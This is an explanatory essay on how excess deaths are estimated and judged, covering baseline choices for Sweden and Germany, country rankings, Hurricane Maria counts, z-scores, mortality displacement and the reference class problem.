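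Some of these baselines are more plausible than others. Kucharski fitted a flexible regression to Swedish data from 2010 to 2019 and found a nearly straight decline, which counts against using a flat average. Data from 2015 to 2019 alone give a steeper decline and so a higher excess. The unusually low figure for 2019 makes it hard to choose between the two periods, and Kucharski concludes that a reliable comparison of Sweden with other countries is nearly impossible.

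The physician Jeremy Faust made the same objection to flat averages in *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness* (Faust and Rasmussen, 2025). He did not know the source of the directors' claim but guessed that it was a paper by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues, which also used the average of 2017–2019. Faust's own graphs of Swedish deaths show, for many age groups, a long downward trend before the pandemic and a clear excess during it.

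Chen and colleagues estimated excess deaths by projecting each country's trend from 2015–2019. For 2020 to 2022, Sweden had 131 excess deaths per 100,000 people, the eighth lowest figure among 34 countries, after New Zealand, Luxembourg, Denmark, Australia, Norway, Israel and Iceland. Over 2020 to 2024, which is closer to the period in the essay, Sweden had the seventh lowest figure, 169 per 100,000, compared with 431 in the United States. Sweden's interval for those five years, from 140 to 199, overlaps with those of Norway, Australia and Canada, so the exact order of these countries means little.

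Sweden thus did better than most rich countries and far better than the United States, which supports much of the directors' case. But Sweden ranks first in the world, as they claimed, only if we assume that its death rate would have stopped falling in 2020. New Zealand and Denmark are well ahead of it in Chen and colleagues' figures for both periods, with intervals that do not come near Sweden's.

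### How a curve doubled Germany's toll

A low death count in 2019 made the trend in Sweden uncertain, and a similar dip in Germany led to a plain mistake. In May 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) published an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021. The World Mortality Dataset, a widely used collection of national death counts, gave 85,123 for the same period. Ferenci's *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* reconstructs what happened.

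The WHO had estimated the trend with a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end. Beyond the last data point, the WHO's type of spline continues as a straight line in whatever direction it was going at the end. Weekly deaths in Germany had been rising since 2015 but were lower in 2019, probably by chance. A straight line fitted to all five years keeps rising into 2020 and 2021, but the spline bent to follow the dip and was heading downwards when the data ended. The WHO therefore expected deaths to fall in a country where they had been rising for years, and most of the resulting gap appeared as excess deaths.

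The WHO later gave this as one of two causes. The other was that it had scaled up the German death counts to make up for late or missing registrations, a correction that Germany's excellent registration data did not need. Together the two errors added about 110,000 deaths relative to the World Mortality Dataset, or more than 1,000 a week in a country where around 18,000 people normally die each week.

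The scaling is easy to correct by using the deaths as registered. Some statisticians recommended not using splines in forecasts at all. Ferenci tested whether that was necessary by generating artificial death counts that resemble Germany's, with a slow trend, a seasonal wave, and random influenza seasons and heat waves. Because he also generated the counts for 2020 to 2023, he knew how many deaths a perfect forecast would have predicted. He repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each method and setting.

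The WHO's method did very badly with its original settings but quite well with better ones. The important setting was the number that controls how freely the fitted curve, a spline, can bend. The WHO did not publish the value it used, but the software's default is 10, and the best value in the simulations was 3. Values up to 5 were acceptable if the reference period started earlier than 2015. A rival method by the statisticians Rolando Acosta and Rafael Irizarry also uses a spline, but it switches to a straight line if there are fewer than seven years of data. Under that rule, the WHO would have fitted a straight line to its five years of German data.

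Simple methods had mixed results. The average of past years had a mean squared error about fourteen times that of a linear trend when the true trend was straight, but when the true trend changed direction, the average was marginally the best of the four methods and the linear trend was the worst. Ferenci concludes that no method is best in every case and recommends plotting the data and the forecast before trusting either, which would probably have been enough for Germany.

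Neither the WHO's method nor Ferenci's simulations take account of age. De Nicola and Kauermann's life-table calculation does, and its excess of 0.2% amounts to about 4,000 deaths, far below even the lower figure of 85,123. Most of the difference between these two figures comes from how many more deaths one expects in an ageing country.

### Do rankings of countries hold up?

If a bad baseline moved every country's estimate up or down together, it would do little harm to comparisons between countries. Two studies tested whether estimates move together across many countries, and their results seem to conflict.

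Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, calculated excess mortality for 2020 in 26 countries under sixteen sets of assumptions. They used crude and age-standardised death rates, three reference periods, weekly and monthly data, and four ways of projecting mortality, including a flat average and a linear trend.

Weekly and monthly data gave almost identical results, and so did the three methods with a trend. Including a trend and adjusting for age made much bigger differences. With age-standardised rates, the flat average gave a lower excess than the trend methods in every country, but the gap ranged widely, from 26 deaths per 100,000 people in New Zealand to about 130 in Lithuania. Adding a trend moved Lithuania from the eleventh-highest excess to the highest. Italy, which has one of the world's oldest populations,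 rose to the top when crude rates replaced standardised ones.

Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2022), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, studied 33 countries using every possible reference period of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019. There are 66 such periods, from eleven single years to one period of eleven years. For each period, they averaged the death rates in each of five age groups and applied those averages to the population of 2020 and 2021.

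Depending on the reference period, Estonia's excess for 2020–2021 ranged from −10.8% to +11.0%, and Sweden's from −12.5% to +4.2%. Yet the ranking of countries stayed mostly the same. The United States had the highest excess with 49 of the 66 reference periods, and South Korea had the lowest with 58. Sweden was seventh lowest on average, so even flat-average baselines do not give it the lowest excess over those two years.

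The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they varied different things. All 66 of Levitt and colleagues' baselines are flat averages of age-specific rates. Mortality fell in all their countries between 2009 and 2019, so choosing earlier years raises expected deaths in every country. They never added a trend or dropped the age adjustment, the two changes that most changed the rankings in the other study. Their result shows that rankings are fairly stable among flat averages, but it would not reveal a bias that all flat averages share.

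A flat average understates excess mortality in countries where mortality was already falling, as the Swedish case suggests. South Korean mortality fell by about 23% in the nine years before the pandemic and American mortality by less than 3%, so the understatement is much larger for South Korea. The two countries probably still belong at opposite ends of the ranking. Compared with 2018–2019 alone, American mortality rose by about 18 percentage points in the pandemic years, more than in any other country in the study, while South Korea's kept falling. Countries in the middle are much closer together, so the choice of baseline can easily change their order.

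The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. Nepomuceno and colleagues found that most pairs of their rankings had a correlation above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Even with a correlation that high, a single country can move many places. If one of 26 countries jumps from eleventh place to first and the ten above it each drop by one, the correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.96. Such a ranking is therefore reliable for comparing broad groups of countries, but not for judging how a single country such as Lithuania did.

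Levitt and colleagues defend leaving trends out. Death rates need not keep falling, they argue, and in rich countries with ageing, frailer populations the decline may be unsustainable. A model that projects a steep fall will show excess deaths even in a country that has a good year. This is a fair objection to projecting a trend over a window as long as 2020–2024, but it is weaker for one or two years. Leaving the trend out is also a forecast, because it assumes that mortality would have stopped falling at once. Where mortality has fallen for a decade, that is less likely than the decline continuing a little longer. Nepomuceno and colleagues recommend using standardised rates and a trend, with a reference period long enough to show a stable trend.

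### American overdose deaths

Drug overdose deaths in the United States are a harder case because they had no stable trend to begin with. In *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality*, Krishna, Charpignon and Majumder (2025) compared models on monthly national deaths involving opioids, stimulants, benzodiazepines and alcohol. They fitted each model to data from 2015–2019 and projected it over 2020–2023.

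The standard statistical model, SARIMA, forecasts each month from earlier months and a fixed seasonal pattern. It gave about 103,000 excess deaths over the four years. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a series one step at a time and retains some of what came before, gave about 74,000. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, gave up to 143,000.

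Deaths had begun to climb in late 2019. The LSTM's forecast continued the climb, so it predicted many deaths in the following years and left fewer to count as excess. The transformer's forecast was almost flat, so nearly all of the later rise looked like an effect of the pandemic period. Like the Swedish baselines, the two forecasts differ in how far they continue a recent change.

Krishna and colleagues consider the LSTM's 74,000 the most credible, partly because of a test on 2019 using models trained only on 2015–2018. The LSTM's 95% prediction intervals contained about 97% of the actual months, against 54% for SARIMA, so they reflected the size of its errors far better. They also describe the LSTM as the most accurate model in that test, but their own table shows smaller errors for two other neural networks. Those networks then produced flat forecasts and a larger excess.

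Krishna and colleagues also favour the LSTM because its projection came closest to the deaths that occurred in 2020–2023. This is a poor reason to prefer it, since a model that predicted those deaths perfectly would give an excess of zero, whatever effect the pandemic had. They themselves say that accuracy has no meaning for a world without the pandemic, and one good test year cannot show which forecast of the next four was right. The range from 74,000 to 143,000 summarises what is known better than any one of the figures, but it leaves out the possibility that a change in the drug supply would have altered the trend even without COVID-19.

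### Why an excess does not identify a cause

Even a perfect baseline would not show what killed the extra people, because different combinations of causes can produce the same excess. If a virus kills 100 people in a town, delayed operations kill 20, and influenza kills 30 fewer than usual, the excess is 90. It is also 90 if the virus kills 60, delayed operations kill 30, and influenza kills the usual number.

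An excess-death estimate is the same whatever caused the deaths, so separating the causes requires other evidence, such as who died and when. In New Zealand, Plank and colleagues found that the excess closely followed reported COVID-19 deaths in timing and age, which is good evidence that the virus caused much of it. The NIH directors offer nothing comparable for their explanation of Sweden's record. Faust agrees that a healthier population would suffer less in a pandemic, but points to phone-mobility data showing that Swedes stayed at home in 2020 without orders, and to Sweden's universal healthcare and sick leave.

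The choice of baseline was central to a dispute over a paper in BMJ Public Health. In June 2024 Saskia Mostert, then at the Princess Máxima Center in the Netherlands, and three co-authors reported 3,098,456 excess deaths in 47 Western countries from 2020 to 2022. There were 1,033,122 in 2020, 1,256,942 in 2021 and a preliminary 808,392 in 2022, according to *Excess death rates due to pandemic persisted in Western countries*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Mostert and her colleagues stressed that the excess had stayed high despite containment measures and vaccines, called this "unprecedented", and urged governments to investigate the causes.

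The figures cannot show whether vaccines contributed to the deaths, as newspapers reported they might have. Deaths rose in 2021, the first full year of vaccination, but the virus also circulated for all of that year, whereas it had reached most of these countries only in the spring of 2020. Without vaccines, the toll in 2021 might have been lower or far higher, and a yearly total is compatible with both. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age and health could help to decide between these possibilities, but the paper contained no such comparison. Within weeks, the publisher, BMJ Group, announced an expression of concern and said that the researchers had looked only at trends in excess mortality, not at its causes.

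BMJ Group retracted the paper on 11 August 2026, citing misinformation in the discussion of possible causes and the small amount of original work. The Princess Máxima Center had examined the conduct of two of the authors and found no fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, but it judged their conclusions misleading, selective and too focused on harms from vaccination.

Retraction Watch's *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality* reports that those two authors, Minke Huibers and Gertjan Kaspers, asked for the retraction because they feared that others would misuse the paper, though they reject the charge of misinformation. Mostert and the fourth author, Marcel Hoogland, opposed the retraction. Mostert told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2026 that she and her co-authors had claimed no certainty about causes, and had only drawn attention to three things that were new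 in the pandemic: the infection, the containment measures and the vaccines. She also said the passage on measures and vaccines had grown because reviewers asked them to delete it or support it with more evidence. She later offered to add a section on how vaccines reduce mortality, but the journal considered this insufficient.

Mostert's defence is correct on the arithmetic, since an excess is a good reason to look for causes and all three were candidates. But the institution found that the authors largely ignored other explanations and cited the literature one-sidedly, and a reader would have been left with a suspicion that the death counts did not support. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who helped create the World Mortality Dataset, on which the paper relied, thinks the journal acted too slowly and missed the more basic problems. He had been asking for a retraction since June 2024, and he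 maintains that the authors copied from his work, although the institution found otherwise. BMJ Group gave two reasons for the retraction, and neither was an error in the figure of three million excess deaths, which came from estimates that Our World in Data had already published.

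## When is a death toll out of the ordinary?

Deaths rarely match even a good baseline exactly. To decide whether an excess deserves attention, epidemiologists compare it with how much deaths vary in ordinary weeks or years.

### Z-scores and alert thresholds

A z-score is the distance of an observed count from its baseline, in units of the normal random variation. The formula in EuroMOMO's *What is a z-score?* is essentially

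*z* = (*O* − *B*) / *s*,

where *O* is the observed number of deaths, *B* is the baseline and *s* is the standard deviation of deaths around the baseline in the data used to fit it. If a country expects 1,000 deaths in a week, with a standard deviation of 40, and 1,100 people die, the z-score is 2.5.

EuroMOMO also raises the counts to the power of 2/3 before it calculates z-scores, because small counts are lopsided. When 10 deaths are expected, the count can be more than 10 above that number but never more than 10 below it. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, a week with 20 or more will occur about once in 290 weeks. The simple formula gives a week with 20 deaths a z-score of 3.2, which makes it look rarer than it is, because a normal distribution would produce a score that high only once in 1,300 weeks. With the 2/3 power, the z-score is 2.8, or about once in 375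 weeks, which is much closer to the Poisson figure.

An alert usually requires more than one high week. EuroMOMO's *Frequently asked questions about mortality monitoring* defines mortality as "increased" after three weeks in a row at least 2 standard deviations above the baseline, and as "substantially increased" after three weeks at least 4 above. Two weeks can be enough if deaths are far above the lower threshold.

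The three-week rule is meant to exclude chance. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of weeks have a z-score above 2, so each country would exceed that threshold about once a year by chance. The network had 26 participants in autumn 2026, counting the parts of the UK separately, so at least one of them would exceed it by chance in almost half of all weeks. If weeks were independent, three such weeks in a row would occur in any one country only about once in 1,600 years. Weeks are not independent, because cold spells and influenza outbreaks can last longer than a week, but long runs are still much better evidence than single weeks.

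The rule suits epidemics better than sudden disasters. An earthquake that kills thousands in a morning would produce one very high weekly z-score but might never meet the three-week condition. The map in EuroMOMO's *Graphs and maps* (2026) uses a separate scale for single weeks, from "low excess" for z-scores between 2 and 4 to "extraordinary high excess" above 15.

EuroMOMO's *Methods* describes a baseline based on spring and autumn weeks, which leaves out the influenza deaths of a typical winter. As a result, the network finds increased mortality in many winters. This helps it notice epidemics quickly, but a high z-score in January does not show that the month was worse than other Januaries.

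Z-scores also depend on the size of the population. Suppose deaths rise by 5% in two countries, one with 10,000 expected deaths a week and the other with 100, and that weekly deaths in both follow a Poisson distribution. The large country has 500 extra deaths against a standard deviation of 100, so its z-score is 5. The small one has 5 extra deaths against a standard deviation of 10, so its z-score is 0.5. EuroMOMO's map would show a moderate excess in the large country and none in the small one, although the risk to each inhabitant had risen by the same proportion. For the same reason, the network sometimes detects an excess in a whole population but not in any single age group. A z-score shows how clearly an excess stands out from random variation, but the relative excess is a better measure of its severity.

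### One event in three windows

The observation window can change a z-score even more than population size does. For example, an event might kill 1,500 people within a week in a place where 60,000 die each year. Deaths there normally vary by 50 from week to week and by 1,000 from year to year.

| Window | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | Relative excess | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,154 | 50 | 130% | 30 |
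| One year | 60,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.5 |
| Five years | 300,000 | 2,236 | 0.5% | 0.67 |

The last standard deviation assumes that years are independent. Their variances then add, which gives √5 × 1,000 ≈ 2,236 over five years. If bad years tended to follow bad years, the standard deviation would be larger and the z-score even smaller.

Weekly deaths in this example are not independent. If they were, the yearly standard deviation would be √52 × 50 ≈ 361, and the event would have a yearly z-score of about 4. The figure of 1,000 is more realistic because a severe influenza season raises deaths for many weeks together. A long window therefore contains slow variation that hardly appears in a short one.

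The weekly window is best for detecting whether something has happened and whether hospitals and undertakers need help. Chance would never produce a z-score of 30. The yearly window is useful for comparing the event with other things that make a year good or bad. About one year in fifteen would have an excess of 1,500 or more by chance, so someone who saw only the yearly totals could easily mistake the disaster for a bad influenza season. The five-year window can show whether mortality has shifted permanently, which matters to a pension fund. An excess this large would occur by chance in a quarter of five-year periods.

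The 1,500 deaths are still real, but a z-score of 0.67 means that no one could detect them from the five-year total alone, just as no one could detect one expensive dinner from a household's yearly spending.

Short windows can also hide deaths. If the same 1,500 deaths were spread evenly over a year, there would be 29 extra deaths a week, a z-score of about 0.6. That is too small to trigger a weekly alert, and the excess would stand out more in the yearly total, where the z-score is 1.5. The window should therefore match the time over which the event could plausibly kill people. It is best to choose it before looking at the deaths, because otherwise it is too easy to pick one that makes the toll look large or small.

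### Shares of a year's deaths

Another way to judge a death toll is to divide it by the country's total deaths that year. Our World in Data's *Is it fair to compare terrorism and disaster with other causes* does this for the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the United States, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti.

| Event | Deaths | All deaths that year | Share |
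|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 | 3,005 | About 2.4 million | 0.13% |
| Japan, 2011 | About 19,000 | 1.25 million | 1.5% |
| Haiti, 2010 | More than 230,000 | 335,000 | Almost 70% |

All three tolls were far outside anything their countries had seen in recent decades, but their shares of the year's deaths differ by a factor of more than 500. Much of the difference comes from population size. In Haiti, where about 100,000 people died in a normal year, an attack that killed 3,005 would have caused nearly 3% of the year's deaths. A cause can also have a large share without being unusual, as heart disease does every year.

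A yearly death toll can hide a rare event, as American mortality statistics for 2001 show. The September 11 attacks killed nearly half as many people in a morning as die in the whole country on an average day. But life expectancy reached a record 77.2 years, and the age-standardised death rate fell from 869 to 855 per 100,000, according to CDC's *HHS Study Finds Life Expectancy in the U.S. Rose to 77.2 Years* (2003). Heart disease deaths fell by nearly 4%, which was more than enough to outweigh the attacks. The attacks were obvious in the homicide rate, which rose by nearly 17% but would have fallen slightly without them.

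Looking only at terrorism makes 2001 stand out even more in both counts below, but the size of the contrast differs between them. In most years since 1970, terrorists killed fewer than a hundred people in the United States. Our World in Data gives 68 deaths for 2016 alone, while CDC's *Deaths from Terrorism in the United States* gives only 9 for 2002 to 2016. CDC relies on the causes coded from death certificates, while Our World in Data uses the Global Terrorism Database, which also includes borderline cases, as its *Share of deaths from terrorism* (2023) explains.

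The 2011 earthquake and tsunami visibly raised Japan's death total for the year, but they accounted for only part of the increase. Japan recorded 1,253,066 deaths in 2011, 56,054 more than in 2010, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *平成 23 年(2011) 人口動態統計(確定数)の結果* (2012), a summary of the year's vital statistics. The disaster caused 18,877 of the 2011 deaths, about as many as Japan normally has in six days. Deaths from all other causes rose by about 37,000, or 3%, so attributing the whole increase to the disaster would make it look three times as deadly as it was.

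Haiti's share is so high that even a large error in the toll would not change the conclusion. The blog Slate Star Codex puts the toll at about 100,000, less than half of Our World in Data's figure. If that is right, the earthquake still caused about half of all deaths in Haiti that year, rather than 70%. The excess relative to a normal year falls more sharply, from roughly 220% to 95%. The share falls less because it cannot exceed 100%, so it grows slowly once a toll is very large. The earthquake was barely noticeable in the world's total deaths. Our World in Data reports that in years with such exceptional disasters, all natural disasters together caused a little more than 0.4% of that total.

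### Hurricane Maria

Investigators could count most of the victims in New York or Japan one by one, but Puerto Rico's official count hardly included the deadliest effects of Hurricane Maria. The hurricane struck the island on 20 September 2017, and by December the government had recorded 64 deaths from it, fewer than the about 84 deaths that occur there on an ordinary day.

The count was low partly because the island's Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every disaster-related death. Either the body had to be taken to San Juan, the capital, or a medical examiner had to go to it, often over damaged roads. According to *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*, the government included a death only if the certificate recorded it as hurricane-related. A doctor might record a death that way if the person was hit by flying debris, but would be less likely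 to if a diabetic died after weeks without a refrigerator for insulin.

Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, used a household survey instead of death certificates to count deaths. In early 2018, interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households in areas at different distances from the nearest city, and asked one adult in each who had lived there, moved or died during 2017. The households had 9,522 members, of whom 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of the year. That is a yearly rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people, 62% above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Applying this increase to the whole island gives an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% interval from 793 to 8,498.

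The interval is wide because the sample contained only 38 deaths. At the 2016 rate, about 23 or 24 people in those households would have died anyway, so the entire estimate depends on the other 14 or 15 deaths. Each death in the sample represents more than 300 on the island. The random error in a count of 38 is about 6, which is 16% of all the deaths but more than 40% of the excess. Kishore and colleagues had chosen a sample large enough to detect a 50% rise in mortality, and they did detect a rise, but measuring its size precisely would have taken many more households.

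The survey probably also missed some deaths, because when a person who lived alone died, nobody was left to report it. A correction for this raises the estimate to 5,740, with an interval from 1,506 to 9,889. The households surveyed went without electricity for an average of 84 days before the end of the year. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care, and only about one in ten directly to the hurricane.

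According to GW Today's *GW Researchers*, Puerto Rico's government commissioned another study from George Washington University, and Carlos Santos-Burgoa led it. The results appeared in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*. His team used all registered deaths and estimated expected deaths with a regression on data from July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for age, sex, season, trend and each municipality's level of development. The large number of deaths made random error much smaller, but the team had to decide how many people were still living on the island.

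If the population followed the census estimates, there were 1,191 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with an interval from 836 to 1,544. But many people left after the hurricane. Accounting for their departure lowers the expected deaths and raises the excess to 2,975, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290. The two intervals do not overlap, even though both estimates use the same registered deaths. A narrow interval can therefore give a false sense of certainty when the population size is uncertain.

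| Method | Period | Excess or attributed deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | To December 2017 | 64 | None |
| Household survey | 20 September–December 2017 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |
| Registered deaths, census population | September 2017–February 2018 | 1,191 | 836 to 1,544 |
| Registered deaths, allowing for departures | September 2017–February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |

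Santos-Burgoa's team preferred the higher of its two estimates, which corrects for people leaving Puerto Rico. This was reasonable, because fewer deaths should be expected in a smaller population. The size of the correction should depend on who left. In the household survey, the people who moved out or went missing had a median age of 25, and few people that age would have died had they stayed. But the survey covered only occupied homes, so it missed families who left together, including any older relatives.

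Simply comparing deaths with the previous year gives a result between the two scenarios. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* counts 18,510 death certificates from mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018, 1,650 more than the 16,860 a year earlier. This comparison doesn't adjust for a shrinking population, so it probably understates the toll.

The survey's very wide interval includes both 1,191 and 2,975, so it does not rule out either figure. Its central estimate is higher than the registration study's even though it covers a shorter period, but the random error is large enough that the two results do not contradict each other. Some later accounts misread that central estimate, 4,645, as an upper limit. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*, for example, says that "perhaps as many as" 4,645 people died. The governor accepted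 2,975 as the revised toll, an excess of 22% over the deaths expected for those months, according to HSToday. It is the best supported of the available figures, though the true number could be well outside its published interval.

The length of the window also matters. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* averages sixteen forecasting models to depend less on a single baseline, but it counts deaths only in the month of a storm and the month after. Kishore and colleagues found that mortality in Puerto Rico was still high at the end of December, more than three months after the hurricane. A two-month window is reasonable for comparing many storms, but probably too short for one that cut off electricity for so long.

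### Deaths that would have come soon anyway

A longer window counts delayed deaths, but if it includes mortality displacement, the dip in deaths after a crisis, it also subtracts that dip from the excess and lowers the toll.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,500 people killed in the example would have died later in the same year anyway, and another 400 during the following four years. The excess would be 1,500 in the first week, 900 over the year and 500 over five years. The yearly z-score would fall from 1.5 to 0.9, and the five-year z-score from 0.67 to 0.22. The later dip in deaths would be very hard to see week by week, since 600 fewer deaths spread over the rest of the year is only about 12 a week, against normal variation of 50.

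The excess deaths from any disaster would fall to zero over a long enough window, because everyone dies eventually. A five-year excess in effect counts the people the event killed who would otherwise have lived past the end of those five years. It does not show how many years of life they lost.

After COVID-19, one might have expected a large dip in deaths in countries where the virus killed many old people. Chen and colleagues looked for one in 34 countries by calculating the share of total excess deaths in the pandemic years that later deficits had offset. Poland, for example, had 520 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020–2022 and a deficit of 110 in 2023–2024, so the offset was 110 / 520 = 21%.

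Only three countries had a statistically significant offset: Greece (10%, interval 4% to 15%), Latvia (21%, 14% to 28%) and Poland (21%, 17% to 25%). Denmark's offset was nominally 180%, but its pandemic excess was so small that the interval runs from −217% to 577%. Displacement was more common among the oldest people. At ages 85 and over, it was significant in 10 of the 13 countries with the required pattern of excess and deficit.

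These results depend heavily on the baseline. Greece, Latvia and Poland were among the eight countries where mortality had been rising before the pandemic, so the model projected a continued rise until 2024. If about 1,000 in every 100,000 people die each year and the projected trend is 1 percentage point a year too steep, expected deaths will be about 50 per 100,000 too high after five years. For comparison, Poland's deficit in 2024 was 71 per 100,000. Part of the apparent displacement could therefore come from projecting a rise that never happened. The trend cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the other five countries with rising mortality showed no significant displacement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better health care could also produce a deficit.

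In most countries, deaths did not fall below the baseline. Extending the window from 2022 to 2024 lowers Poland's excess from 520 to 413 per 100,000 but raises Lithuania's from 814 to 1,028. This is good evidence against the idea that later deficits made up for the pandemic's toll. It is weaker evidence about how long the victims would have lived, because continuing deaths from COVID-19 or other causes could have offset any later drop in deaths.

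Hughes, Barnard and colleagues (2026), in *Life lost due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, used the health records of 62 million people in England to estimate how age, illnesses, vaccination, care-home residence and a positive test affected each person's risk of death. For each of the 1.33 million people aged 65 and over who had tested positive, they simulated survival 1,000 times with the effect of the infection and 1,000 times without it. The difference between the two median survival times was the person's estimated loss of life.

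The median loss was 4.8 years for women and 4.4 for men. It ranged from 14.4 years for women aged 65–69 to 1.2 years for men aged 90 and over. These medians cover everyone who tested positive, most of whom survived. Hughes and colleagues applied the results for each age and sex to people with COVID-19 on their death certificates, who were older on average. They estimated that, of those aged 65 and over, 23.5% would have died within a year anyway and 28% would have lived at least five more years.

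Earlier studies based on life tables had put the average loss in England at 9 to 11.5 years. Life tables give a person with heart failure and dementia the same life expectancy as anyone else of the same age, so they overstate how long many victims would have lived. The new estimates may still be somewhat high, because the people who died were probably frailer than others of the same age and sex who tested positive. The estimates also depend on extrapolation, since the data end in September 2022 and most deaths in the simulation without infection come later. The model failed for people under 65, and even for some aged 65–74 it implied that infection lengthened life. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for most victims to have been within a few months of death.

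Hughes and colleagues also used the results to lower the baseline. For example, if someone died of COVID-19 in 2020 but would otherwise have died in March 2022, the team removed that death from the number expected in March 2022. This raised the excess among people aged 65 and over from 115,243 to 173,651 for the period from March 2020 to December 2022. The excess doubled for men aged 85 and over, from 21,134 to 42,468, but rose only from 8,836 to 9,564 for women aged 65–74.

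The two totals measure different things. The lower, unadjusted figure is the number of additional deaths by the end of 2022 compared with a world without the pandemic. The higher one also includes people who died early but would have died by then anyway. Hughes and colleagues describe the lower figure as an underestimate, but it is the right one for excess deaths as usually defined. The higher one is better for counting everyone whose life the pandemic shortened.

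The adjustment is also useful for detecting new problems. Chen and colleagues found no dip in England and Wales. Deaths there were still above the old trend in 2023 and 2024, even though many people who would have died in those years were already dead. Suppose a baseline predicts 10,000 deaths in a week, but 400 of those people died in an earlier wave. If 10,000 deaths are observed, the total matches the baseline but includes 400 more deaths than expected among the people still alive, perhaps because of missed cancer screening or delayed operations.

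## Which past events should a new one be compared with?

A z-score compares deaths with those in ordinary weeks in the same place. To predict how deadly a new event will become, one has to choose other events to compare it with. Different choices of events, or reference classes, can give very different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and its classic version concerns one man's chance of dying.

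### John Smith's prospects

The English logician John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance* (1876), begins with statistics in which eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven years more. An insurer with a thousand such customers can expect about 800 to reach sixty-one. Venn then reverses the problem, starting with one man of fifty, John Smith, and looking for the right statistics for him. Smith is also English and has tuberculosis, and each description, including his age, puts him in a class with its own death rate.

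Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten consumptives. He argued that these figures alone are not enough to decide whether a doctor should send Smith, a consumptive Englishman, to live there. To see why, suppose that 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have lived in Madeira, and that 100 people belong to both groups. The island harmed 900 of the English and helped 900 of the consumptives. The 100 people in both groups could be the 100 English residents who came to no harm, in which case all of them benefited, or the 100 consumptives who got no benefit. Smith's chance of benefiting could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

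The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. To estimate Smith's chance of reaching sixty-one, we should compare him with fifty-year-old men who have tuberculosis rather than with all fifty-year-old men, provided we have data on enough men with the disease. This is sensible advice, and insurers do something similar.

Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, objects that "reliable" is vague. If 10 of 20 similar patients died, the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If 1,000 of 2,000 died, it is probably between 48% and 52%, but a class that large will include many people who are not much like Smith. The rule doesn't specify when to stop narrowing the class. The narrowest possible class contains only Smith, so it has no past cases from which to estimate his risk.

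Hájek also objects that two classes can be equally narrow, or impossible to rank because neither contains the other, like the English and the consumptives. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid for admission. Ten are former Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a former Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

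These numbers settle Alfred's case. Nine of the ten people who paid were Boy Scouts and two were Canadians, so at least one of the Canadians who paid was a Boy Scout. That can only be Alfred, so he paid. Nobody would discover this by choosing the most suitable class and ignoring the others. Real statistics seldom settle a single case, but this example is a good reason to look at all the available classes before picking one.

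A reference class can also have plenty of data and still be a bad choice. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, and so were most of the club's attendants but few of its members. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so she could have told from his clothes that he was not an attendant.

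### Does a different idea of probability help?

The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an outcome in a class. Hájek argues that most other interpretations of probability have it too. The classical interpretation divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how one splits the possibilities into cases. The logical interpretation defines probability as the support that evidence gives to a conclusion, so the answer depends on which evidence one includes. The propensity interpretation defines probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and Smith's situation counts as a different set-up under each description.

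Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid choosing a reference class if they allow any consistent set of beliefs. I may then believe that Smith has a 70% chance of reaching sixty-one without placing him in any class. Hájek objects that nothing then explains why anyone should rely on my 70%, and he calls such accounts "no-theory" theories. A stricter subjectivist will want my belief to match the known frequencies, and then I have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Even if a patient's prognosis is called a degree of belief, the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should determine it.

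Hájek thinks we can dissolve the metaphysical problem of what Smith's probability of survival really is. His solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith has one probability of survival given that he is a fifty-year-old man and another given that he has tuberculosis, and he need not have an unconditional probability as well. Hájek concedes that this leaves the epistemological problem of which probability should guide Smith's doctor.

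### Many predictions and single ones

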